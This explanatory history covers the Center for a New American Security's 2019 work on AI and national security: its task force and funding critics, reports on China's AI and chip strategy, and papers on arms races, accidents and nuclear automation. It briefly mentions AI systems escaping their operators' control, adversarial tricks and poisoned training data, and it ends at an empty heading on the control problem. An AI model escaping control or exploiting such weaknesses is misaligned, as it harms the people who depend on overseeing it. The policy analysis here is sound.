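# The Center for a New American Security's work on artificial intelligence in 2019

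## CNAS and its AI programme before 2019

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that studies US national security. It started its AI programme in 2017. In 2019 its researchers published several reports and articles on artificial intelligence as a source of national power. Gregory Allen wrote about China's AI strategy, and Elsa Kania wrote about the Chinese military. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote about arms races and accidents. In December, Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen published a plan for American AI policy.

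CNAS's 2019 *Form 990*, a tax return, gives the organisation's mission as developing "strong, pragmatic and principled" security and defence policies. CNAS (2025) describes itself as independent and bipartisan. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, calls it progressive and says that former Democratic officials lead it. CNAS raises its money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments. It takes no institutional positions, so each publication carries only its writers' views, and these can conflict. In 2018, for example, two people working with CNAS took nearly opposite views of how much safety a human operator adds to a military AI system.

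### The initiative and its five questions

Scharre, who had earlier helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, led the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative. The available launch dates are approximate. At a March 2018 press briefing, Scharre said the initiative had launched "about a year ago" (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020) places the launch two and a half years before January 2020. Spring or summer of 2017 roughly fits both.

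CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* starts by comparing AI to industrialisation. Industrialisation moved power towards countries that produced coal and steel, and later made oil a strategic resource; AI might move power again. CNAS therefore asked first who would gain, which resources would become more valuable, and how quickly AI would spread. The speed matters because a country that moves first gains little if its rivals can soon copy it.

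Under "the character of conflict", CNAS asked how AI might affect the speed, lethality and controllability of war, and whether it could eventually change the nature of war itself. The next heading was crisis stability, strategists' term for how likely a tense confrontation is to stay short of war. CNAS worried that AI might tempt a state to strike first, or make it harder for leaders to limit a fight. On cooperation, it wanted to distinguish harms that states can avoid only by acting together from those that one state can avoid alone. It also asked how openness among AI researchers affects the chances of cooperation, and how governments would react to a sudden accident or a technological surprise.

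The remaining heading was "AI safety". AI researchers often use the phrase for the problem of building systems whose goals match human intentions, but CNAS meant something closer to weapons safety. An adversary can alter an image so that a recognition system misreads it, or insert false examples into the data from which a system learns. A system can also escape its operators' control, though CNAS left its phrase "control problems" undefined. And competing states can fall into a "race to the bottom", in which each skimps on testing for fear that the others will field their systems first. A government might then deploy a system too early even if it knows how to make it reliable. Of these concerns, the race matters most for the work of 2019 because it makes safety a political problem as well as a technical one.

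### The AI Task Force

On 15 March 2018 CNAS (2018) announced the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (the AI Task Force), a panel to work alongside its researchers. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense and former chief executive of CNAS, chaired it with Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was executive director, and Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, was research director. Allen, Kania and Brendan McCord were on the research team.

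The other fourteen members included three academics, Ed Felten of Princeton, Missy Cummings of Duke and Kathleen Fisher of Tufts. Michèle Flournoy came from the consultancy WestExec Advisors, Tom Arseneault from the defence contractor BAE Systems and Greg Akers from Cisco. Terah Lyons represented the Partnership on AI, and Shivon Zilis had posts at both OpenAI and Neuralink. Amir Husain, another member, ran SparkCognition, a Texan AI company that joined CNAS as a partner in the effort, and used part of the launch briefing to describe the firm's work for the Air Force.

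Scharre gave the panel five aims:

- to keep the United States a leader in AI research;
- to equip federal agencies with the contracts and staff they would need to use AI;
- to prepare for malicious uses, such as automated disinformation or small drones carrying explosives;
- to see that America's own security uses were safe and lawful;
- to help the country stay competitive through the economic change that AI would bring.

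Work compared AI with the Cold War space race and favoured a national AI agency. He expected the panel's job to take about eighteen months, but according to CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security (2018–2023)*, it ran until 2023. CNAS (2021) named Sarah Sewall of the investment firm In-Q-Tel as Work's co-chair and Rasser as executive director. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that executives from the contractors Leidos and Booz Allen had joined the panel.

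It is unclear which publications are the AI Task Force's own. CNAS lists none on the panel's page and files its AI reports on the wider initiative's page, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The best candidate is the December 2019 plan, *The American AI Century*. The web edition has no acknowledgements, and CNAS credits it to individuals, including Scharre and Horowitz. But at the launch event in January 2020, Scharre thanked Task Force members who "helped contribute to this report", and Work described it as coming from the Task Force and the AI group in CNAS's technology programme. Task Force members probably advised, while Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen, whom Scharre named as the authors, did the writing. Allen and Kania belonged to the research team, but that alone does not make their own 2019 publications Task Force reports.

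### What CNAS published in 2018

Scharre and Horowitz wrote the first of the primers, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), for policymakers new to the subject. Work's preface presented it as the "intellectual vector" for the AI Task Force, so it was the panel's starting point rather than its findings. Scharre and Horowitz compared AI with electricity, a technology that changes many activities at once. They explained machine learning through examples such as telling apples from tomatoes, which is hard to do with written rules but which an algorithm can learn from enough labelled pictures. They cautioned mainly that AI systems were "narrow" and "brittle". DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed a separately trained version. A system that excels at one task may also fail abruptly when the setting changes, as it normally does for an army.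 Scharre and Horowitz wrote that machines lacked general-purpose reasoning "at least for now", a sensible qualification because today's general-purpose models no longer fit that description.

Two more primers followed in July. One, by Horowitz, Scharre, Allen and three colleagues, covered AI and international security. The other, CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), proposed six possible sources of national power in AI: the right data, skilled people, computing power, organisations able to change how they work, cooperation between government and industry, and a willingness to act where privacy concerns might restrain other countries. The CNAS team qualified the popular comparison of data with oil, because a mass of mobile phone records is useless for training a system to read satellite photographs. They also doubted that inventing a technology is enough,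 since Britain built the first aircraft carrier but saw it as a way to spot targets for battleships, while the United States and Japan realised it could be used as a floating airfield.

The July primer argues that limited access to hardware could hold rivals back in training advanced AI systems, but do much less once a trained model is in circulation. Training takes a great deal of specialised hardware, but the finished product is software, which others may copy and run far more cheaply. The CNAS team also qualified Work's comparison with the space race. Unlike the race to the moon, which had two contestants, AI had many, including Israel, Russia, Singapore and South Korea. The team thought this could intensify competition and increase the temptation to cut corners on safety.

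In May 2018 Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, published *Technology Roulette*, the most sceptical of CNAS's reports that year. *Technology Roulette* argues that military superiority is not the same as security, because superior weapons deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads soon after its invention, often to states with lower safety standards and less money to spend on them. So the harder the United States pursues superiority, the more complex and opaque systems there will be in the world, and the more often somebody will lose control of one. Danzig drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks. He conceded that nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risk, though his point about deterrence does not depend on an estimate.

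Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, to design systems that fail gracefully, and to work with adversaries on shared reporting, contingency plans and treaties. Danzig thought keeping "humans in the loop" offered little benefit, and less as time went on. Moore had said at the launch of the AI Task Force that final authority must stay with the human, and called this central. These positions are in tension but can both be held, since one can insist on human authority for moral or legal reasons while doubting that it prevents accidents.

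### Donors and critics

Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a programme on global catastrophic risks, paid for Danzig's work. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 for Danzig to finish the manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The foundation shared the view that the national security community should spend more time on accidents. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* records a renewal of $400,352 in September 2018.

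Much larger grants came later. Good Ventures lists $5,149,398 over three years, awarded to CNAS in July 2022 for work on AI policy and governance. It also lists an undated follow-on grant of $8,324,325 over three years, though the earlier grant would have run out in 2025. Smaller grants included two from Open Philanthropy, $116,744 for Scharre's projects on AI and security and $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on military AI. None of this is evidence of who paid for the 2019 reports, because the money for Danzig supported a different project and the two largest grants came years afterwards.

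Critics have paid more attention to defence money. The Center for International Policy, another Washington think tank, counted about $8.9 million in funding to CNAS from the US government and defence contractors between 2014 and 2019. Of the fifty think tanks in the study, only the RAND Corporation received more, with over $1 billion. According to InfluenceWatch, CNAS's donors of $500,000 or more in fiscal year 2020 included the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the State Department.

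The watchdog group Revolving Door Project made the sharpest charge in February 2021. In *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"*, it found that CNAS had made several policy recommendations that would directly benefit its donors, including military contractors. One of the group's researchers repeated the case in Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) and counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the Biden administration.

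CNAS's standing policy addresses the charge in general terms. On its supporters page, CNAS claims "strict intellectual independence and sole editorial direction and control", says it does no lobbying, and promises to name all its donors every year. This disclosure is useful, but the list gives donation amounts in ranges and does not link donations to particular reports.

The critics have shown that CNAS researchers' recommendations overlap with what donors want, but this does not establish whether anyone would have written differently without the money. The AI programme also overlaps with CNAS's donors. BAE Systems, Cisco, Leidos and Booz Allen all had executives on the AI Task Force, and all four companies appear among the donors for the year to September 2024. However, in 2019 Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen proposed export controls that would reduce sales for makers of chip-making machines,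 as well as subsidies for refitting American chip factories. Industry is unlikely to have asked for the export controls. CNAS's relations with the Pentagon have since cooled. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reports that in 2026 the Defense Department announced limits on its ties with several think tanks, including CNAS.

### Beijing and Washington at the start of 2019

China's government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) in July 2017, with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The July 2018 CNAS primer stated that the United States still had no structured national AI strategy.

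President Trump signed the Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence on 11 February 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, which covered research, technical standards, training and international collaboration, and called on federal agencies to prioritise AI in their budgets. It set no spending targets, which Rasser, Lamberth and Riikonen later criticised.

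Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. According to its *Final Report*, the commission was to advise the President and Congress on developing AI for the country's security and defence needs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Work was vice chair while also helping to lead the AI Task Force. In January 2020 Work spoke of "a lot of interaction" between the commission, Scharre's team and the White House. Later agreement between the NSCAI and CNAS researchers is therefore poor evidence that the two groups reached their conclusions independently.

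## What CNAS researchers reported about China's AI plans, February to June 2019

On 6 February 2019, five days before Trump signed the executive order on AI, CNAS published *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019). Allen made sixteen numbered judgments about what China's leaders believed, what they wanted and how likely they were to get it. He thought much American commentary was wrong about these things.

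### Allen's trips and sources

Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018. He attended a diplomatic conference in Beijing in July, a military conference there in October and an investors' conference in Hong Kong in November, and made a fact-finding visit to Shenzhen in December. He met foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research organisations, think-tank scholars and company executives. He considered their remarks alongside public speeches and Chinese policy documents, many of which he read in English translations by Kania, the Oxford researcher Jeffrey Ding and others.

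This is good evidence of what well-placed people in China were prepared to tell an American, but weaker evidence of what they believed. Allen kept many of his sources anonymous, so readers cannot check the private remarks or judge how senior the speakers were. Conferences for foreigners also attract people whose job is to talk to foreigners, such as Fu Ying, a legislator and former diplomat who is the most prominent person Allen cites as concerned about AI. He mentioned in a footnote that she helps to advance Chinese interests among American think tanks. He also conceded that generalising about so large a leadership was "inherently presumptuous".

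Chinese officials read American work on AI closely, and a Chinese government think tank's white paper of September 2018 summarised a report that Allen had co-written the year before. When officials told him of familiar worries about AI and war, they may have been repeating American analysis, or they may have reached the same conclusions independently. Allen took this close reading as a sign of competence and wanted Washington to translate Chinese writing as diligently.

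Two dates in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) look wrong. The web edition places some talks over drone sales in November 2019 and cites an essay by Kania from 29 October 2019, both long after publication. The PDF dated February 2019 has the same dates, so they are probably mistakes for 2018, not later edits. Allen's source for the drone talks is a news story from 9 November 2018, and he dates another essay from Kania's publisher, the Hoover Institution, to 29 October 2018.

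### Fear of an arms race, and weapons for one

Allen wrote that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, considered AI decisive for both military and economic power. The AIDP had made this official policy. In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, which the party reserves for its priorities, and told colleagues that China must keep core AI technologies in its own hands. Allen put planned national and local spending in the tens of billions of dollars. At least two regional governments had each promised to spend 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion.

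Some people in the same establishment sounded alarmed about AI. Fu told the July conference that countries should cooperate to head off the threat it posed. One official worried that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", since a state that risks machines instead of soldiers may be more willing to attack. A scholar at a PLA think tank privately favoured something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, but doubted it would be easy, because AI is cheap, spreads quickly and is hard to monitor.

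Meanwhile, China's armed forces were pressing ahead with AI. Officers expected today's warfare, which relies on information networks, to give way to what they had begun to call "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would run weapons and help commanders make decisions. At the October forum Zeng Yi, an executive of the arms manufacturer NORINCO, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He compared future AI systems to the brain and today's equipment to the hands, and said that an "AI cluster" might replace human command. Zeng's company had a commercial interest in such weapons, but the PLA had published similar ideas. In 2016 a publication from its joint command centre cited the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, over the champion Lee Sedol as proof of AI's potential in command.

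Allen's evidence of China's capability is weaker than his evidence of its ambition. He relied on the manufacturer Ziyan's own website to describe the autonomy of the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram armed helicopter drone that Ziyan had sold to the United Arab Emirates. His best-supported military finding is that the National University of Defense Technology set up two research centres in Beijing in early 2018, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, and that each soon had more than 100 researchers. That was large for a government laboratory, but SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, had about 600 research staff.

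Allen thought the Chinese officials who said they worried about an arms race could be sincere, since states often regret an arms race while taking part in it. His best evidence against their sincerity was China's position at the United Nations in April 2018. China endorsed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have affected almost nothing.

The military's enthusiasm rested partly on the idea of "leapfrog development", in which a country that is behind skips a stage. For example, most Chinese consumers never had credit cards and went straight to paying by phone. In the military version, American strength in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft becomes a burden, because the companies, services and politicians attached to them will resist spending on replacements. China had fewer such interests to overcome. It had tripled its military budget between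 2007 and 2017, and its officers already regarded much of their equipment as obsolete. Allen gave the example of cheap, long-range unmanned submarines, which might let China threaten carriers without building an equal fleet of its own. He presented the theory as China's and did not say whether he thought it was right.

### How the PLA studies the United States

On 6 June 2019, CNAS published *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* by Work, the co-chair of the AI Task Force, and Greg Grant. The paper starts with the American idea of an "offset", the use of better technology to make up for smaller forces. In the 1950s Eisenhower offset Soviet numbers with battlefield nuclear weapons, and from the 1970s the Pentagon did so by linking long-range sensors to guided weapons. Work and Grant argued that China had, in turn, set out to offset American technology.

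They traced this to the Gulf War of 1991. Only 8 per cent of the weapons that American forces used in it were guided, but the one-sided result impressed armies everywhere, and in 1993 President Jiang Zemin told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Two humiliations added urgency. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan, which the PLA could not even track, and in 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In Work and Grant's account the PLA then planned three phases, first competing from inferiority, then reaching rough parity in guided weapons and the networks that direct them, and finally gaining superiority. They divided the effort into five parts:

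- industrial espionage and the sharing of technology between civilian firms and the military;
- ways to cripple an opponent's command and communications;
- long-range missiles for an effective first blow;
- secret weapons kept back for a war;
- world leadership in AI, for later military use.

Work and Grant acknowledged that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims in these terms. They inferred the strategy, "with the benefit of hindsight", from what the PLA had bought and written. The inference is plausible, and real military spending rose by at least 620 per cent between 1996 and 2015, which shows serious intent. But the PLA might have acquired many of the same missiles without a long-term plan, by buying whatever seemed useful against American carriers each year.

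The argument was not new either. Work had outlined five steps at CNAS's 2018 conference and repeated them in a February interview, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019). The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) said the points would be familiar to readers who had followed the Chinese military. It found it more interesting that the Third Offset, the Pentagon's more recent search for a technological edge, was recast as a way to disrupt China's offset. Work was the main architect of the Third Offset, so he was also defending his own policy.

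Work and Grant describe the PLA as first reaching parity in the present generation of equipment, whereas in Allen's account it leapfrogs, skipping a generation. Both could be true if the PLA wanted missiles for parity and AI for what came afterwards.

Kania studied how an army learns when it is not fighting. On 7 June, the day after Work and Grant's report, she testified in Washington before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The commission's agenda, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), lists her on the opening panel with Ding and with Helen Toner of Georgetown University. That September, in a presentation titled *Learning without Fighting*, Kania (2019) explained that the PLA has to innovate in peacetime and without recent combat experience. It had therefore turned to more realistic exercises, new research in military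 science, and more war games and simulations. Kania thought that data analysis, virtual reality and better simulations could help it make up for its present shortcomings.

This complicates the hope of leapfrogging. Old equipment may be easy to give up, but inexperience is harder to overcome, and a simulation can reflect only what its designers know about war. Allen made a related point in a footnote about AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed its predecessor by playing against itself. Self-play works well for Go because the rules are complete, but Allen noted that for many other activities the simulator is an imperfect substitute for the world.

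Outside evidence of the PLA's progress remains scarce. In testimony CNAS (2024) posted on 1 February 2024, five years after Allen's report, one of its researchers described China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy".

### Strong applications, weak foundations

Allen had more evidence about commercial AI. A 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing described "a race of 'two giants'" between China and the United States. It ranked China first in AI research papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital, and second in companies and total talent. Allen agreed that China was in the top group. DJI had 74 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, and SenseTime was among the leaders in computer vision and exported surveillance systems to three continents. China also used AI in Xinjiang, where the government was persecuting the Uighur minority, and a general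 in its armed police boasted about this to the October forum.

The Tsinghua team counted 18,232 AI specialists in China, of whom only 977 (about 5%) were in the top tier, and 28,536 in the United States, of whom 5,518 (about 19%) were. The investor Kai-Fu Lee replied that the gap hardly mattered, because AI had entered an age of implementation in which large numbers of good engineers are an advantage. Some researchers at leading Western laboratories told Allen that they agreed, because others quickly reproduce any breakthrough. Many of the people he met in China disagreed, and the education ministry was planning to train 500 more instructors and 5,000 more top students.

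Chinese officials and executives named three other weaknesses. China had little influence over technical standards, which can force a whole industry to pay for the patents of whoever shaped them. None of the popular software frameworks, the ready-made toolkits developers use to build AI systems, came from China. SenseTime had written its own, called Parrots, but no computer scientist Allen met outside the company had heard of it. China also depended on foreign chips. Even DJI got about 35 per cent of its parts, by value, from the United States, and it wrote all its flight software in California.

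Ding was more sceptical at the June hearing, largely because he asked what "national AI capabilities" should mean. His testimony, which appears as CSET's *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, breaks these capabilities down in three ways. It compares scientific inputs and outputs; separates the layers of the industry, from the foundations through general AI technology to finished applications; and considers fields such as computer vision and language processing separately. On this basis, Ding concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States.

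Ding's scheme also makes sense of Allen's evidence. Papers and patents are outputs, and counting them tells little about quality. China's commercial successes were mostly in the application layer and in computer vision, while the weaknesses that worried its officials were in the layers below applications. A ranking that combines all of these can produce "two giants", but it hides how much China relied on American components. Allen and Ding disagreed more about which facts to emphasise than about the facts themselves.

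Because China depended on foreign technology, its leaders decided to keep buying it for the time being while learning to do without it. In 2018 American export restrictions had brought the telecoms company ZTE close to bankruptcy within weeks. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences cited the case to senior legislators that November as a disaster not to repeat. Allen did not expect the policy to end in Soviet-style stagnation, because China used foreign technology, legally or illegally acquired, to build companies that could sell abroad. The Soviet Union had given its smuggled chip-making machines mainly to the military, so its civilian industry never grew large enough to compete.

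The military would still benefit through military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's term for deliberately sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. According to Allen, nearly all major Chinese technology companies worked extensively with the military and security services, and Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law allowed the state to compel their cooperation. In 2018 the government named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime its "AI Champions". SenseTime executives told Allen that the title gave its holders a privileged role in setting standards and some assurance that state-owned companies would not compete with them.

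### The case for older chip factories

Allen expected non-military competition over AI to centre on semiconductors, a claim he credited to Tim Hwang, a member of the AI Task Force. Training on large datasets and generating artificial data by simulation both take enormous amounts of computation. SenseTime alone had 15,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. Nvidia designed most of the world's GPUs in California, TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, and China had no major producer.

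China could design chips, however. Huawei's Kirin 980 was one of only two 7-nanometre phone processors in the world. The figure is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer processes and more tightly packed circuits. But the Kirin 980 was made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, was only introducing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung.

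Allen thought specialised AI chips might let China avoid this obstacle. A chip built only for AI can devote its whole area to the few kinds of calculation AI needs, while a GPU has to support many others. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) used a 28-nanometre process, which Chinese factories already had, and Google claimed it was 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of its time and used far less power for the same work. If good design could make up for an older process, China could combine its strong designers with the factories it had. Older processes also had a large market, with more than half of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2018 coming from chips at 28 nanometres or older.

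The example gives Allen's argument only limited support. The Nvidia GPU in Google's comparison was also a 28-nanometre chip, so the result shows how much specialisation helps when both chips are made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. An American company can also design a specialised chip and have it made on TSMC's newest process. Google's first TPU could only run finished AI systems, not train them, and Allen had said that computing power mattered most for training. His argument is stronger for inexpensive chips in cameras, cars and appliances.

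### The five-year forecast

Allen predicted that within five years China would probably have "a defensible competitive advantage across many AI application markets" and would at least narrow the gap with foreign firms in many segments of the chip market. He based this partly on state funding. A state chip fund founded in 2014 had invested 138.7 billion yuan ($20.5 billion), and press reports put its successor at 300 billion yuan, though it eventually raised about 204 billion. His prediction assumed no major change in American policy to increase competitiveness and no major economic crisis in China. He had also warned that a bubble in Chinese technology shares could slow China's progress.

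The condition about American policy stopped holding before the five years were up. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. But a new factory takes years to build, so the subsidies can't have made much difference by February 2024. The export controls of October 2022 worked faster. Allen, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described them that month as a policy of strangling large parts of China's technology industry. They don't fit his wording well, because they were meant to hold China back. In 2019 he had argued that Washington had more power over its own competitiveness than over China's, and should set its priorities accordingly.

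Taken literally, the forecast therefore lapsed in 2022, but it can still be compared with what happened. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, which had hoped to reach that stage in the early 2020s. TSMC had made the Kirin 980 at 7 nanometres in 2018, so SMIC was about as far behind in phone processors as it had been in 2019. Chinese manufacturers did, however, add a great deal of capacity for older kinds of chip. Allen wrote of "many" segments, not the most advanced one, so this half of the forecast was probably right.

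Access to the best manufacturing equipment, the obstacle Allen put first, proved harder for China to secure than he expected. A European deal to supply China with machinery for 7-nanometre chips had encouraged him, but the Dutch government never allowed the machine to ship. It used extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers need for the most advanced chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had apparently built a prototype of its own. China would still have to turn the prototype into a machine that a factory could run every day. Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan of CNAS responded to the report with an article on a loophole in export controls that was helping Chinese chip production.

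The half about applications is harder to judge. Allen named no markets and set no threshold, and DJI already dominated consumer drones, so its dominance there cannot count as a gain. He also did not discuss large language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early one, eight days after his report came out. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American. Chinese developers are some months behind, though they have the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One would expect a lag that short from Kai-Fu Lee's argument about quick imitation, but a growing number of top researchers in China could also explain it.

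## What CNAS researchers said about arms races and accidents, April to December 2019

Some of the Chinese officials Allen met had said they feared an arms race. Two months after Allen's report came out, Scharre argued in *Killer Apps*, published in Foreign Affairs on 16 April 2019, that American talk of such a race was itself a danger. He extended the argument in July for a UN workshop. In December he, Horowitz and the defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green published a paper on how automation might affect nuclear deterrence.

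### The argument of "Killer Apps"

Scharre started from the premise that AI systems are powerful but unreliable, as he and Horowitz had explained in their 2018 primer. They can also be fooled. Researchers had stuck a few small black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Testing finds some of these faults but never all of them, and it takes more time and money for AI than for ordinary military hardware.

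He then asked readers to imagine a government with an AI system that could break into its adversaries' computer networks unnoticed. Whoever deployed such a system first would gain a large advantage, so a government that suspected a rival of building one, rightly or wrongly, would be tempted to cut its own testing short. If several governments reason this way, they all end up relying on inadequately tested systems. The leading country is in danger too, because its own systems or its rivals' may malfunction.

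Scharre wanted more money for safety research. He also wanted "red teams" to attack government AI systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy did, and talks with China and Russia about uses of AI that might cause escalation or a loss of control. He asked officials to tone down their language, since talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. His example was Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, who had said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". Scharre complained that Griffin had shown no awareness of the risks.

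In a TIME profile, Scharre conceded that worrying about accidents is a minority view among national security specialists, who tend to prioritize staying ahead. He did not want the United States to stop competing, and the December plan for American leadership in AI lists him as a contributor.

Scharre's argument is weakest where he claims that fear of a rival leads to less testing. He cited the self-driving car industry as a precedent, but named no military AI programme that had skipped tests because of what another country was doing.

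### What armies might do with AI

The July workshop was part of a series that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs ran with two American research groups, the Stanley Center and the Stimson Center, with Swiss funding. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association also contributed a paper. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2019) told the participants that militarising AI was no more worrying in itself than militarising electricity. Armies could use it to classify objects, spot unusual behaviour, predict what an adversary would do and manage supplies. He expected the largest effects in command and control. In the computer game Dota 2, AI players had beaten people with the same units by processing information and coordinating better.

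He was more specific about accidents here than in *Killer Apps*. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. An army can't test its systems this way, because wars are rare and exercises never fully reproduce them. A military system might therefore pass every test and still fail in its first battle.

An autonomous system that works perfectly can also cause trouble. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets did shoot one down, the Americans changed their minds. An autonomous system would have carried out the original decision.

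Speed worried Scharre most in cyberspace, where an attack can have global effects in seconds. In 2012 a faulty algorithm cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes. Stock exchanges limit such damage with "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices move too fast. No outside authority can suspend a war in the same way, so Scharre thought states would have to build limits into their own systems. He thought arms control for AI as a whole was about as unrealistic as arms control for industrialisation, but that treaties on particular uses might work.

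### Automation and nuclear weapons

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) asked what happens when one side doubts that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The paper depends on the concept of second-strike capability, a state's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both sides have this capability, neither gains by striking first, and leaders who receive an ambiguous warning can wait before responding.

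CNAS researchers described two opposite mistakes that people make with machines. In a "trust gap", people refuse to rely on a machine that outperforms them. Experiments have found that people prefer human forecasters to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. In "automation bias", people defer to the machine instead of using their own judgement. Participants in flight simulators with very good but imperfect automation missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed it even when their training indicated that the plane might be in danger.

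In 2003, early in the Iraq War, American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side, partly because of automation bias. The crews had the final decision on whether to fire, but they trusted their automated radar, which had wrongly identified the aircraft as threats. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot force.

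In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, did the opposite. A satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Petrov had distrusted the system partly because it was new. Petrov also thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing.

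A person in the loop was therefore a safeguard in only one of the two cases. Petrov's reason for doubt also fades with time. Horowitz and colleagues warned that people will come to trust a system that performs well throughout peacetime, even though nobody can know how it would perform in the crisis it was built for. They suggested that a warning screen should show what the sensor measured, which in Petrov's case was a flash, and leave the interpretation to the operator.

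Their central prediction was that the less sure a state is of surviving a first strike, the more risk it will accept from automation. The best historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation. By most accounts, once officers had switched it on in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether the military leadership was still in contact. If it received no communication from them for a set period, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic it was, and some say the Soviet Union never put it into service. Guaranteed retaliation was reportedly meant to calm Soviet leaders, so that they would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

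Horowitz and colleagues applied the prediction in three areas:

- **Early warning and command and control.** Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and were investing in AI to help them detect one.
- **Uninhabited delivery vehicles.** Drones can patrol for longer than crewed bombers, but their owners can lose control of them, as the United States did with a stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011.
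- **Conventional systems.** AI might make ordinary war so fast, or so one-sided, that the losing side turns to nuclear weapons.

Even at its reported top speed, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the waters between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not recall it, Russia and the United States might be negotiating an end to a war while it was still on its way. Defense One (2020) repeated a report that Russia aimed to field Poseidon by 2027.

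The three men doubted the popular fear that swarms of cheap drones would expose nuclear submarines. An attacker would have to find, identify, track and hit every submarine at nearly the same time, using small sensors with a short range and slow underwater communications. But they thought a government that merely believed its submarines were exposed might raise its alert level or let field commanders launch.

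They also made a substantial case for automation. Better data processing could reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to think. If each side could see clearly what the other was doing, a surprise attack would be harder to carry out and less tempting. Automation could also keep communications working under attack. They did not claim to know whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

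Later events only partly support the prediction. It implies that China's doubts about its arsenal should lead to risky automation, and 80,000 Hours reports Scharre's view that American drones and satellites have made China feel vulnerable. But he describes China responding with a massive build-up of nuclear weapons. China also agreed with the United States that humans should control decisions to use them. A state can evidently respond to insecurity by building more missiles, though China could also be automating in secret.

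AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that authoritarian rulers are especially reluctant to hand such decisions to anyone or anything else. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch. Horowitz and his co-authors had raised the opposite possibility, that a ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces to depend on fewer people. Both are guesses about how dictators think, with very few cases to check them against.

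### The control problem and the "robot uprising"

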